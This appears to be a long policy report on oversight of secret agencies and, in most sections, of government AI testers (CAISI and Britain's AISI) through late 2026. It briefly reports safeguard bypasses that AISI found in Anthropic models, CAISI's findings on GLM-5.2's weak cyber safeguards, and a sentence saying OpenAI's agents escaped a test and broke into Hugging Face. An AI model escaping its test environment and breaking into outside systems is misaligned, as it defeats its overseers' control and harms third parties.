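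Other things did not change. The Church Committee wanted Congress to write detailed charters for the intelligence agencies, but the bills failed. It also recommended publishing the total intelligence budget, which Congress did not require until 2007. The Justice Department decided not to prosecute anyone for the CIA's mail opening. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) credits the committee with making surveillance of citizens the exception rather than the routine. That is fair for the years just after the inquiry, but by 2006 the NSA was again collecting records on most of the population.

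### Snowden and the telephone records

Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, copied many classified files and took them to Hong Kong, where he met three journalists. On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first of the files, an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It required part of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls for three months.

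Officials argued that the programme saved lives. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. That figure combined cases involving the phone records with cases involving foreigners' messages collected under Section 702. When senators pressed him in October 2013, he conceded that the phone records had made a difference in perhaps one or two cases.

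The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could test these claims because its members could read the classified case files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program*, published on 23 January 2014, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to an investigation's outcome, as quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. The board knew of no previously unknown plot that the records had directly helped to uncover, and it recommended ending the programme. Two of its five members, Elisebeth Collins Cook and Rachel Brand, dissented. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, and that phone records could also help by showing investigators where no threat existed.

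The phone records programme's best success story was the conviction of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to Somali militants. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the programme had been illegal. It added that officials' public statements about the programme's part in his case did not match the classified record. Without Snowden's leak, neither the court nor Moalin's lawyers could have examined those statements properly.

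In December 2013 one federal judge held that the programme was probably unconstitutional, and 11 days later another held that it was lawful. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised it, because the power to obtain "relevant" records could not cover records of almost everyone's calls.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015. The NSA had to stop collecting phone records in bulk that November. Phone companies kept the records instead, and the NSA could get them only with a court order based on a specific term, such as a suspect's number. The act also let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases.

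This reform took two years. The Senate blocked a similar bill in November 2014 and passed the final one only after the underlying power had expired on 1 June 2015. The sunset clause forced that vote, although Snowden had supplied the evidence. In 2018 the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records collected under the narrower replacement, because phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. It shut the system down in early 2019, and the legal power lapsed the next year. The oversight board later reported that the system had cost about $100 million and produced very little useful intelligence.

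Congress kept renewing Section 702, which Snowden had also exposed, and the reforms barely touched what the NSA collects abroad under presidential orders. Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Technology companies moved faster than Congress, encrypting much more of their traffic because they feared losing foreign customers.

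### Why scrutiny surges and fades

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, argues that legislators normally pay modest attention to intelligence until a scandal or failure makes headlines. They then investigate intensely, pass reforms and return to their old habits until the next shock. The University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight* quotes him calling Congress "a reactive institution". He compared ten shocks since 1947 and found that heavier press coverage often went with more energetic oversight.

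This fits the aftermath of Hersh's story well, but the comparison can't show that coverage caused the oversight, since a worse scandal would produce more of both. Research on other subjects helps a little. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2017) compared American news coverage with congressional hearings and found that an extra story drew more attention from Congress during a sudden surge of coverage than at quieter times. If the same is true here, steady reports about badly designed AI tests might draw less attention than one dramatic failure, even if the tests did more damage.

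Journalists also depend on leaks that governments mostly allow. As of 2013, US prosecutors had brought fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in the country's history, according to the abstract of law professor David Pozen's *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), reproduced by beSpacific. Pozen argues that this is partly because leaks are useful to senior officials, who can use them to test a policy, warn a foreign government or damage a rival without taking responsibility. If officials punished every unauthorised leak, he explains, readers would recognise the remaining stories as official plants and trust them less.

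Sagar (2013), a political scientist, argued that governments tolerate leaks because they have little choice. Leakers are hard to identify, trials can reveal more secrets, and much of the public dislikes it when the government goes after the press. This is probably only part of the explanation, and digital records have since made leakers easier to catch. The American Constitution Society (2017), a liberal legal group, cited a count in which the Obama administration had prosecuted more leakers than all previous administrations combined.

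Pozen's argument is better at explaining who gets punished. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave notebooks containing classified information to his biographer and received probation in 2015. Reality Winner, a young NSA contractor, sent a news outlet one report on Russian election hacking and received more than five years in prison. An official who leaks that an AI model has found a dangerous software flaw may be helping the agency, and so can expect more leniency than an engineer who leaks that the agency's safety test doesn't work.

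### What the law lets people publish

American law protects publishers far better than it protects their sources. In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, had copied. The Nixon administration got a court to halt the series. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying prior restraint, or blocking publication in advance. But the ruling did not protect newspapers from prosecution after publication, and some justices suggested that a prosecution might succeed.

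Prosecutors would probably use the Espionage Act of 1917, the main American law against leaks. Under the Act, passing national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. Arguing that the public needed to know is not a defence. The Act's wording is broad enough to cover journalists, but the government has never convicted a conventional news reporter under it for publishing a secret. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to name their sources to a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges. *The Role of News Leaks in Governance* (Kielbowicz, 2006) discusses the case.

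British law is stricter. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a present or former member of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ commits a crime by disclosing anything about the agency's work without permission, even if the disclosure does no damage. For other officials and contractors, prosecutors generally have to prove damage. Journalists can also commit an offence by knowingly publishing a damaging secret. The maximum sentence is two years, and the act has no public interest defence. Prosecutors are still cautious because of juries and politics. In 2004 they dropped their case against Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator who had admitted leaking an American request for help with spying on United Nations delegations.

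British editors also receive defence and security media advisory notices, in which a joint committee of officials and journalists asks them to seek advice before publishing five kinds of information, such as details of current operations. The committee cannot punish editors who ignore the notices. But British governments can ask a court for an injunction, and can get one more easily than American governments can. In July 2013, after officials threatened legal action, *The Guardian* destroyed computers in London that held Snowden's files, while GCHQ staff watched. It continued to report from copies in New York.

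Freedom-of-information laws help reporters less with secret agencies than with other parts of government. In the United States, special statutes protect the CIA and the NSA beyond the general exemption for classified material, and an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies could withhold a company's confidential commercial information without showing that its release would seriously harm the company's competitive position. The ruling makes it easier for a government tester to withhold what AI developers tell it.

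Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has a similar exemption for commercial interests, but the department must weigh it against the public interest. The exemption for information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them is absolute, so the department doesn't have to weigh the public interest. This applies even when an ordinary department holds the document, so a request to AISI's parent department about work with GCHQ could fail on that ground alone.

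### Leak investigations and press access in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has pursued journalists' sources much more aggressively than its recent predecessors. In April 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, cancelled a rule that had protected reporters from secret seizures of their phone records in leak investigations.

On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. They took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a smartwatch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge bars government from ‘wholesale’ search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices* (2026). They were looking for evidence against a Pentagon contractor they had arrested six days earlier. In February Magistrate Judge William Porter ruled that he would search the devices himself instead of letting Justice Department lawyers do it. He criticised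 the department for not mentioning in its warrant application a 1980 law that restricts such seizures. He also wrote that the search had ended Natanson's access to her confidential sources, as CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop* reported.

That spring prosecutors subpoenaed reporters from the *Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* to testify before a grand jury. Stelter and Rabinowitz (2026) reported in *Trump’s DOJ withdrew subpoenas targeting Washington Post and WSJ reporters* that Trump had pushed for this by handing the acting attorney general a stack of articles marked "Treason". Both papers fought the subpoenas in sealed proceedings, and the government withdrew them in June.

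In July the Justice Department tried again, issuing subpoenas for testimony and phone records two days after *The New York Times* reported security concerns about the president's new aircraft, a gift from Qatar. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) described a hearing at which the judge challenged almost every part of the government's approach. Prosecutors dropped the subpoenas the same day, but the FBI's director said in September that the leak investigation was continuing.

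Prosecutors can also get records from technology companies without a reporter's knowledge. In one leak investigation, they obtained an order for 18 months of journalists' LinkedIn metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. A second order barred LinkedIn from telling the journalists. They had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5% appeared related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*. On 10 November, a federal appeals court unanimously held that the demand was too broad. It refused to cancel the order and instead told the lower court to narrow it, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*, so prosecutors may still get some of the records.

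The Pentagon has made it harder for reporters to meet sources. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their passes instead of accepting rules that could penalise them for seeking unauthorised information. *The New York Times* sued, and in March 2026 a judge ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press. Blackburn (2026), in *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*, reports that the Pentagon then closed the reporters' workspace and required an escort for every journalist in the building. The same judge ruled against the new policy, but an appeals court has left the escort rule in force while it considers the case. Dreid (2026), in *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*, reports that one appeals judge said at a hearing in November that the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in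 sheep's clothing".

The press has won most of these cases, and no reporter is known to have testified. That may not reassure a source, such as a contractor who knows how the Pentagon uses a frontier model, because a judge might not step in before investigators read the reporter's messages.

### How much harm has disclosure done?

The case against disclosure is serious. A government can't take back a published secret, and foreign informants may refuse to help a country that can't protect them. Officials may also be unable to prove the damage without revealing more. Leakers rarely know enough to judge what an enemy could learn from a document, and many take more than they need. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said that Snowden had done "tremendous damage", and that most of the files he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Most of the evidence for the damage is blacked out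 in the published version of its report, so outsiders can't assess it.

Where outsiders have been able to check, officials have often exaggerated the harm from leaks. The Nixon administration told the courts that publishing the Pentagon Papers would gravely harm national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued its case in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat from the publication. In 2010 the country's top military officer said that WikiLeaks, which had published military files leaked by the soldier Chelsea Manning, might already have blood on its hands. The general who led the Pentagon's review of the damage testified in 2013 that he knew of no one named in the Afghan files whom the Taliban had killed because of the leak.

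Claims of harm can also weaken an inquiry. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the head of the CIA's station in Athens. An American magazine had named him as a CIA officer, and an Athens newspaper had printed his address. Ford administration officials used his death to argue against further disclosures, although neither the Church nor the Pike committee had revealed his name. Despite a warning from the CIA, Welch had also moved into a house that local people knew as the station chief's. Publishing his name and address was still reckless. In 1982 Congress made it a crime to expose covert agents.

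In 2022 a British official accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces. From September 2023 a court order banned the press from reporting the leak or even the order's existence, because the Taliban might use the list to find the people on it. The government spent heavily on a secret relocation scheme and did not tell Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. A judge lifted the order in July 2025 after an official review concluded that the list was unlikely to have greatly increased the danger to them, though some of the Afghans affected disputed this. There were good reasons for secrecy at first, but it also kept Parliament from questioning the policy for almost two years.

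American officials have offered little public evidence for their recent claims about leaks and national security. The Pentagon said that its access policy had produced a "meaningful reduction" in leaks that could endanger lives, AP (2026) reported, but the statement gave no figures. When the White House barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico in September 2026, it accused them of publishing sensitive or classified information. Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, restored their access and found that the government had not explained how any of the stories damaged national security (WQCS, *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House*, 2026).

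## Who checks the American AI testing centre?

CAISI should be easier to oversee than the NSA or the CIA, because its staff can describe how it is run without revealing state secrets. But in 2026 the White House forced out its director and told the centre to stop publishing reports on AI models. When members of Congress asked why, they cited news reports.

### An office without a statute

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without an act of Congress. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the president's direction, and that it would stay inside NIST (2025). Congress has since funded the centre, but no law set out its duties when Transformer examined its position in the summer of 2026.

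This leaves the executive branch a lot of freedom. No statute requires CAISI to test a particular model, publish what it finds or tell Congress when someone blocks a report. The commerce secretary can rename the centre or give its work to another office. The president doesn't need the Senate's approval to appoint or remove the centre's director.

Developers can also decline testing, and neither they nor the rest of the government has to act on CAISI's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private firms that evaluate their safety practices, but can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role this leaves for government testing, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

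After CAISI's last permanent director left in July 2026, NIST director Arvind Raman also became CAISI's acting director, and he was still running it in November. His NIST post requires Senate confirmation, so committees can question a confirmed official about the centre. But he has to divide his time between CAISI and the rest of NIST, which has a budget of $1.85 billion.

### A small budget

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly because some leave out a loan. Members of the U.S. House (2026) told appropriators in an April letter that Congress had provided $55 million for NIST's AI research, including $10 million for CAISI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal technology. Transformer therefore put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, while the Associated Press counted only the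 $10 million appropriation. The same difference explains why the Associated Press put the budget of Britain's AISI at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times.

Congress has less control over the loan than over the appropriation. Executive branch officials approve each loan from the fund, and agencies generally have to repay at least part of the money.

Two larger figures are only proposals. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. A separate draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. In either case, appropriators would still have to provide the money.

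Congress gains little leverage by threatening to cut CAISI's small budget. Many members want the testing to continue, and officials who would prefer security agencies to do it might welcome a cut. CAISI could also lose staff who would be hard to replace, such as Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

Offering more money would work better. Another $10 million would double CAISI's appropriation and add only about 0.5% to NIST's budget. In return, Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation, or to tell the relevant committees when an outside official blocks one. To punish interference, Congress could withhold money from the offices responsible, such as those of the commerce secretary or the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Appropriators often hold back part of an agency's money until it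 delivers a report.

### How the White House took control

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later. Chris Fall replaced him. Some officials thought Burns was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which Hindustan Times republished from *The Wall Street Journal*.

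In May the Commerce Department removed from its website the announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week the *Journal* reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies, including the NSA, in charge of a classified benchmark, and some officials complained that this duplicated CAISI's work. CAISI kept testing models but could no longer publish most of its findings.

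That summer the administration made Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer described a struggle for influence among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Because the results were unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether they supported the restriction.

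The government has a reasonable security argument for stopping some reports. Models such as Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, and a report could expose a failed safeguard before the developer has fixed it. A short pause also makes sense while agencies decide which results to classify. But when the *Journal* asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were working together on Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing an excellent job. She did not make the security argument.

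CAISI still published some evaluations. On 17 July it released its findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models. Later that month CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

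Publishing these results was less risky than publishing results on a closed American model, since attackers could download the Chinese models and look for the same weaknesses themselves. But the security argument for secrecy is weaker for a general summary of an American model's results, especially once the model has been released. In late 2024 the centre, under its old name, published joint reports with AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Today's models are far better at hacking, so CAISI might now need to leave out more detail, but it could still say what it tested and whether it found serious problems.

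Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISI had lost two directors since April.

### Questions from Congress

The first of the main letters came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd, who wrote on 30 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026) sets out his argument that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in its models. Budd (2026) sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, which suggests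 that he thought the White House was making the decisions.

On 3 August five Senate Democrats wrote to Lutnick, Cairncross, Kratsios and three other senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators asked how the administration decided to limit access to advanced models, and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They were mainly concerned about the restrictions on access, but could not judge them without knowing what the government's tests had found.

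Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the testing agreements from the website, and the halt to CAISI's model assessments (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this, but the key findings it published on GLM-5.2 do not mention propaganda or censorship.

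Khanna's letter shows a drawback of relying on press reports. It says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him, so Lutnick could have answered by correcting that point and ignoring the rest. Khanna asked for a response by 1 September.

In another letter, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety. They wrote to Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

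None of these officials appears to have published a reply. The law did not require them to answer the letters, and Khanna, as a member of the minority, could not issue a subpoena. From January 2027, the Democratic chairs of the committees that oversee NIST could demand the order that stopped CAISI's reports, if it exists in writing.

### The change to scientific integrity rules

On 19 August the Commerce Department weakened its scientific integrity policy, which is meant to protect its researchers from political interference. It deleted commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, along with a provision for independent review of methods and other scientific work. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) described the changes in a letter to Lutnick and asked him to explain them.

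Most of the criticism has concerned official statistics. The department changed the policy a day after its Census Bureau published a widely criticised report on noncitizens voting in the 2020 election. But the policy applies to all the department's agencies, so it also covers CAISI, which is part of NIST. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) on 14 October, Ron Wyden listed NIST among the bodies whose work he thought was at risk, but did not mention CAISI. He asked Lutnick to reply by 9 November.

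The change took away a rule that CAISI's researchers could have cited if an official delayed or altered their findings. The publication halt began in June, under the old policy, so the change did not cause it. The old rule did not prevent the halt, perhaps because officials could say they were acting for security rather than political reasons. Wyden also cited the Information Quality Act, which requires agencies to maintain the quality and objectivity of information they release to the public. That law is of little help when CAISI has not published a report.

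### A new name and a new line of command

In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". By 30 September NIST was using the new term on its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). By early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its second new name in about 17 months.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Clayton leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

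On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement. The article did not name the office, so it may not be the new force. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Some people think CAISI could gain more prominence, and perhaps more money, if the president's advisers saw its work regularly. The argument has some force, because CAISI had little influence on the Mythos decision even though it had tested the model. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and developers still publish flaws that AISI finds. But CAISI's annual appropriation was still $10 million in November.

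Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the president or the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that Clayton's and Michael's roles showed that the administration treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion. He argued that this approach overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

The informality is a particular problem for Congress. CAISI is still formally part of NIST, so Lutnick and Raman would normally answer for it at a hearing. But if a White House adviser phoned CAISI staff and told them to delay a report, Lutnick and Raman might not know, and there might be no document for a committee to demand. Presidents of both parties have also resisted letting their closest advisers testify, on the grounds that a president needs confidential advice. A formal order could give CAISI the same access to the White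 House and let Congress see who was in charge.

Freedom-of-information requests may also become less useful. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's immediate staff, and agencies can withhold much of their internal advice. In early November Cairncross's office declined to release key documents about the administration's voluntary AI testing framework, after reaching an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

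### What only reporters revealed

Without the press, the public would know very little about these decisions. Anyone could see that the announcement of the testing agreements had disappeared from the website, but it was unnamed people who told the *Journal* that the White House had played a part in removing it. They also told the paper about the order to stop publishing model assessments. The Associated Press's two sources asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. Axios reported that the White House had met its deadline for the testing framework, but by early August the administration had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it.

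These leaks worked as the fire alarms that McCubbins and Schwartz described. Insiders spoke to reporters, and Budd and Khanna both cited press reports when they wrote to the administration. So far, this has not led to a public explanation or a change of policy.

Some of the sources probably had their own reasons to talk. The *Journal* described a dispute in which some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI was also lobbying to protect CAISI, and a company that already works with a civilian tester may prefer it to security officials who could delay a release. These interests are a reason to be careful about claims that Cairncross wanted more power, but they cast little doubt on the halt itself, which Transformer and the Associated Press also reported.

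The centre has published the two assessments of Chinese models and, according to NIST, has issued advice under its new name on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The Associated Press therefore exaggerated slightly in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI did not tell the public in any of these publications what it had found in the leading American models.

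Reporters have learned much more about how officials run CAISI than about what its tests find. One reason is that a federal employee who illegally discloses a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year. Developers can publish a tester's findings themselves, but this has revealed little about what CAISI found. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

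Even a leaked test score might reveal little. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is right could miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. To judge whether CAISI's tests are any good, a committee would need the full record of what the models did, which reporters are unlikely to get.

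## Who checks the testing bodies in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere?

Britain also moved its AI testing institute, AISI, closer to the centre of government in 2026, but it did so openly. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July. Andy Burnham then became prime minister, broke up that department and put the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a government announcement. Parliament therefore knows which ministers answer for AISI, and it has questioned them several times since. It has much less power over the American companies whose models AISI needs.

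### AISI's legal status, money and links to intelligence

No act of Parliament created AISI or sets out its duties, so ministers can change it as they like. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

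The government has promised a law on AI but has not passed one. In June 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would make testing compulsory before release. Clark (2025) replied in July, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, that they would bring forward AI legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* noted earlier press reports of a bill that would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Burnham's reorganisation instead brought AISI closer to ministers.

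AISI's budget is probably between $80 million and $90 million a year, judging by comparisons with CAISI in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) and in Transformer. Parliament votes only on a total for the whole department, not on AISI's budget separately.

Several of AISI's links to the intelligence agencies are public. Its interim director was a former GCHQ official, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises companies and the public on cyber defence. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the two had published joint guidance on preparing for attacks that use frontier AI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI needs the centre's expertise to test whether a model can break into a computer network, but working more closely with the centre lets the government classify more of AISI's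 work.

The Record reported that the July reorganisation also moved the officials who make cyber policy to the culture department, separating them from AISI. A committee examining how Britain is preparing for AI-driven cyberattacks might now have to question two departments and GCHQ.

### Which body may examine what?

Commons select committees usually follow one department each, and AISI no longer fits neatly under any of them. Onwurah's committee covered AISI's old department, which no longer exists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has questioned AISI most since then. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gives its formal remit as the business department and associated public bodies, which do not include AISI. The committee does have a link to AISI through Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who holds posts in both the business department and the Cabinet Office. The Public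 Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers the Cabinet Office, but it also has to oversee the whole civil service.

Any of these committees can ask AISI for evidence, because select committees can send for people and papers well outside their own departments. But AISI's staff are civil servants, who give evidence on behalf of ministers, and government rules let ministers decide which officials appear and what they may discuss. If a minister refused a committee's demand for the full results of a test, the committee would have to ask the House of Commons to order their release, and the government normally has a majority there.

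The National Audit Office has a stronger right to documents. It could examine whether AISI spends its money well, and would not depend on ministers to choose its witnesses. But by law it cannot question the merits of government policy, so it could not object to voluntary testing itself. The Public Accounts Committee takes evidence on the Office's findings. In March 2025 the committee criticised the government's record on using AI in public services, noting that departments had published only 33 records of the algorithms they used.

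The Intelligence and Security Committee has no clear authority over AISI. It can oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, as well as other security work listed in a memorandum agreed between the committee and the prime minister. The 2013 memorandum lists parts of the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office, but it predates AISI by ten years. The committee can question the National Cyber Security Centre, and could ask GCHQ what it learns from AISI's tests. To investigate AISI itself, the committee would probably need the prime minister to agree to extend the list. It has complained for years that governments keep giving security work to units outside its remit.

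Committees sometimes write to security bodies they do not formally oversee. The chair of the Treasury Committee, which deals with banks and public finance, wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI models on 25 June 2026. The public could read the letter only in September, when the committee posted it as *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026).

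### What Parliament has asked AISI

Written questions have produced little detail. In October 2025, Narayan said in an answer about compulsory testing that AISI evaluated models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2025). Narayan gave the same figure in another answer six months later (Narayan, 2026). MPs could not tell from these answers how many models AISI had tested in between, or which models it had asked for and failed to get.

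The Lords got further in June 2026, when a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch, including flaws that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had gone ahead with the launch anyway, and that AISI should have the legal power to delay or stop such a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models, but said that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors. It is unclear from the exchange whether Anthropic had fixed some of the flaws first, but AISI could not have stopped the launch in either case.

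At least one committee has had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. In July the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. AISI took almost two months to confirm the request, and then proposed a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*: "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." AISI had just changed departments, which may explain part of the delay. But the committee said it needed the meeting to finish its inquiry, and it could not set a date by itself.

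That September Onwurah also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), questioned the government's links to the industry as well. Matt Clifford, who used to advise the prime minister on AI, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

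AISI appeared in public before the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. The committee first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how they worked with AISI. AISI and senior officials came last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs could therefore compare, on a single day, what former employees, companies and the government's own testers said about the same risks. American legislators have mostly had to send letters about CAISI and wait for replies.

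The committee's report, published on 18 November, praised AISI's expertise but found ten gaps in the system around it. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get a model before release or hear about an accident, nor does it settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wanted a separate regulator with the power to delay or stop a release, with AISI supplying technical evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had made a similar case in July, arguing that AISI was "disconnected from regulatory action", in the words of MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

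A separate regulator would help with oversight too. If AISI had to approve models as well as test them, it might hesitate to admit that it had missed a flaw. A regulator would have its own reasons to find out when AISI's tests were wrong. But developers might stop confiding in AISI if they knew that anything they revealed could reach a regulator.

On 30 November Burnham took AISI's advice to Parliament's Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other committees. He said AISI believed, though it was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. At his request, AISI published its warning that day in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. AISI's website still described it as part of the department that Burnham had abolished in July.

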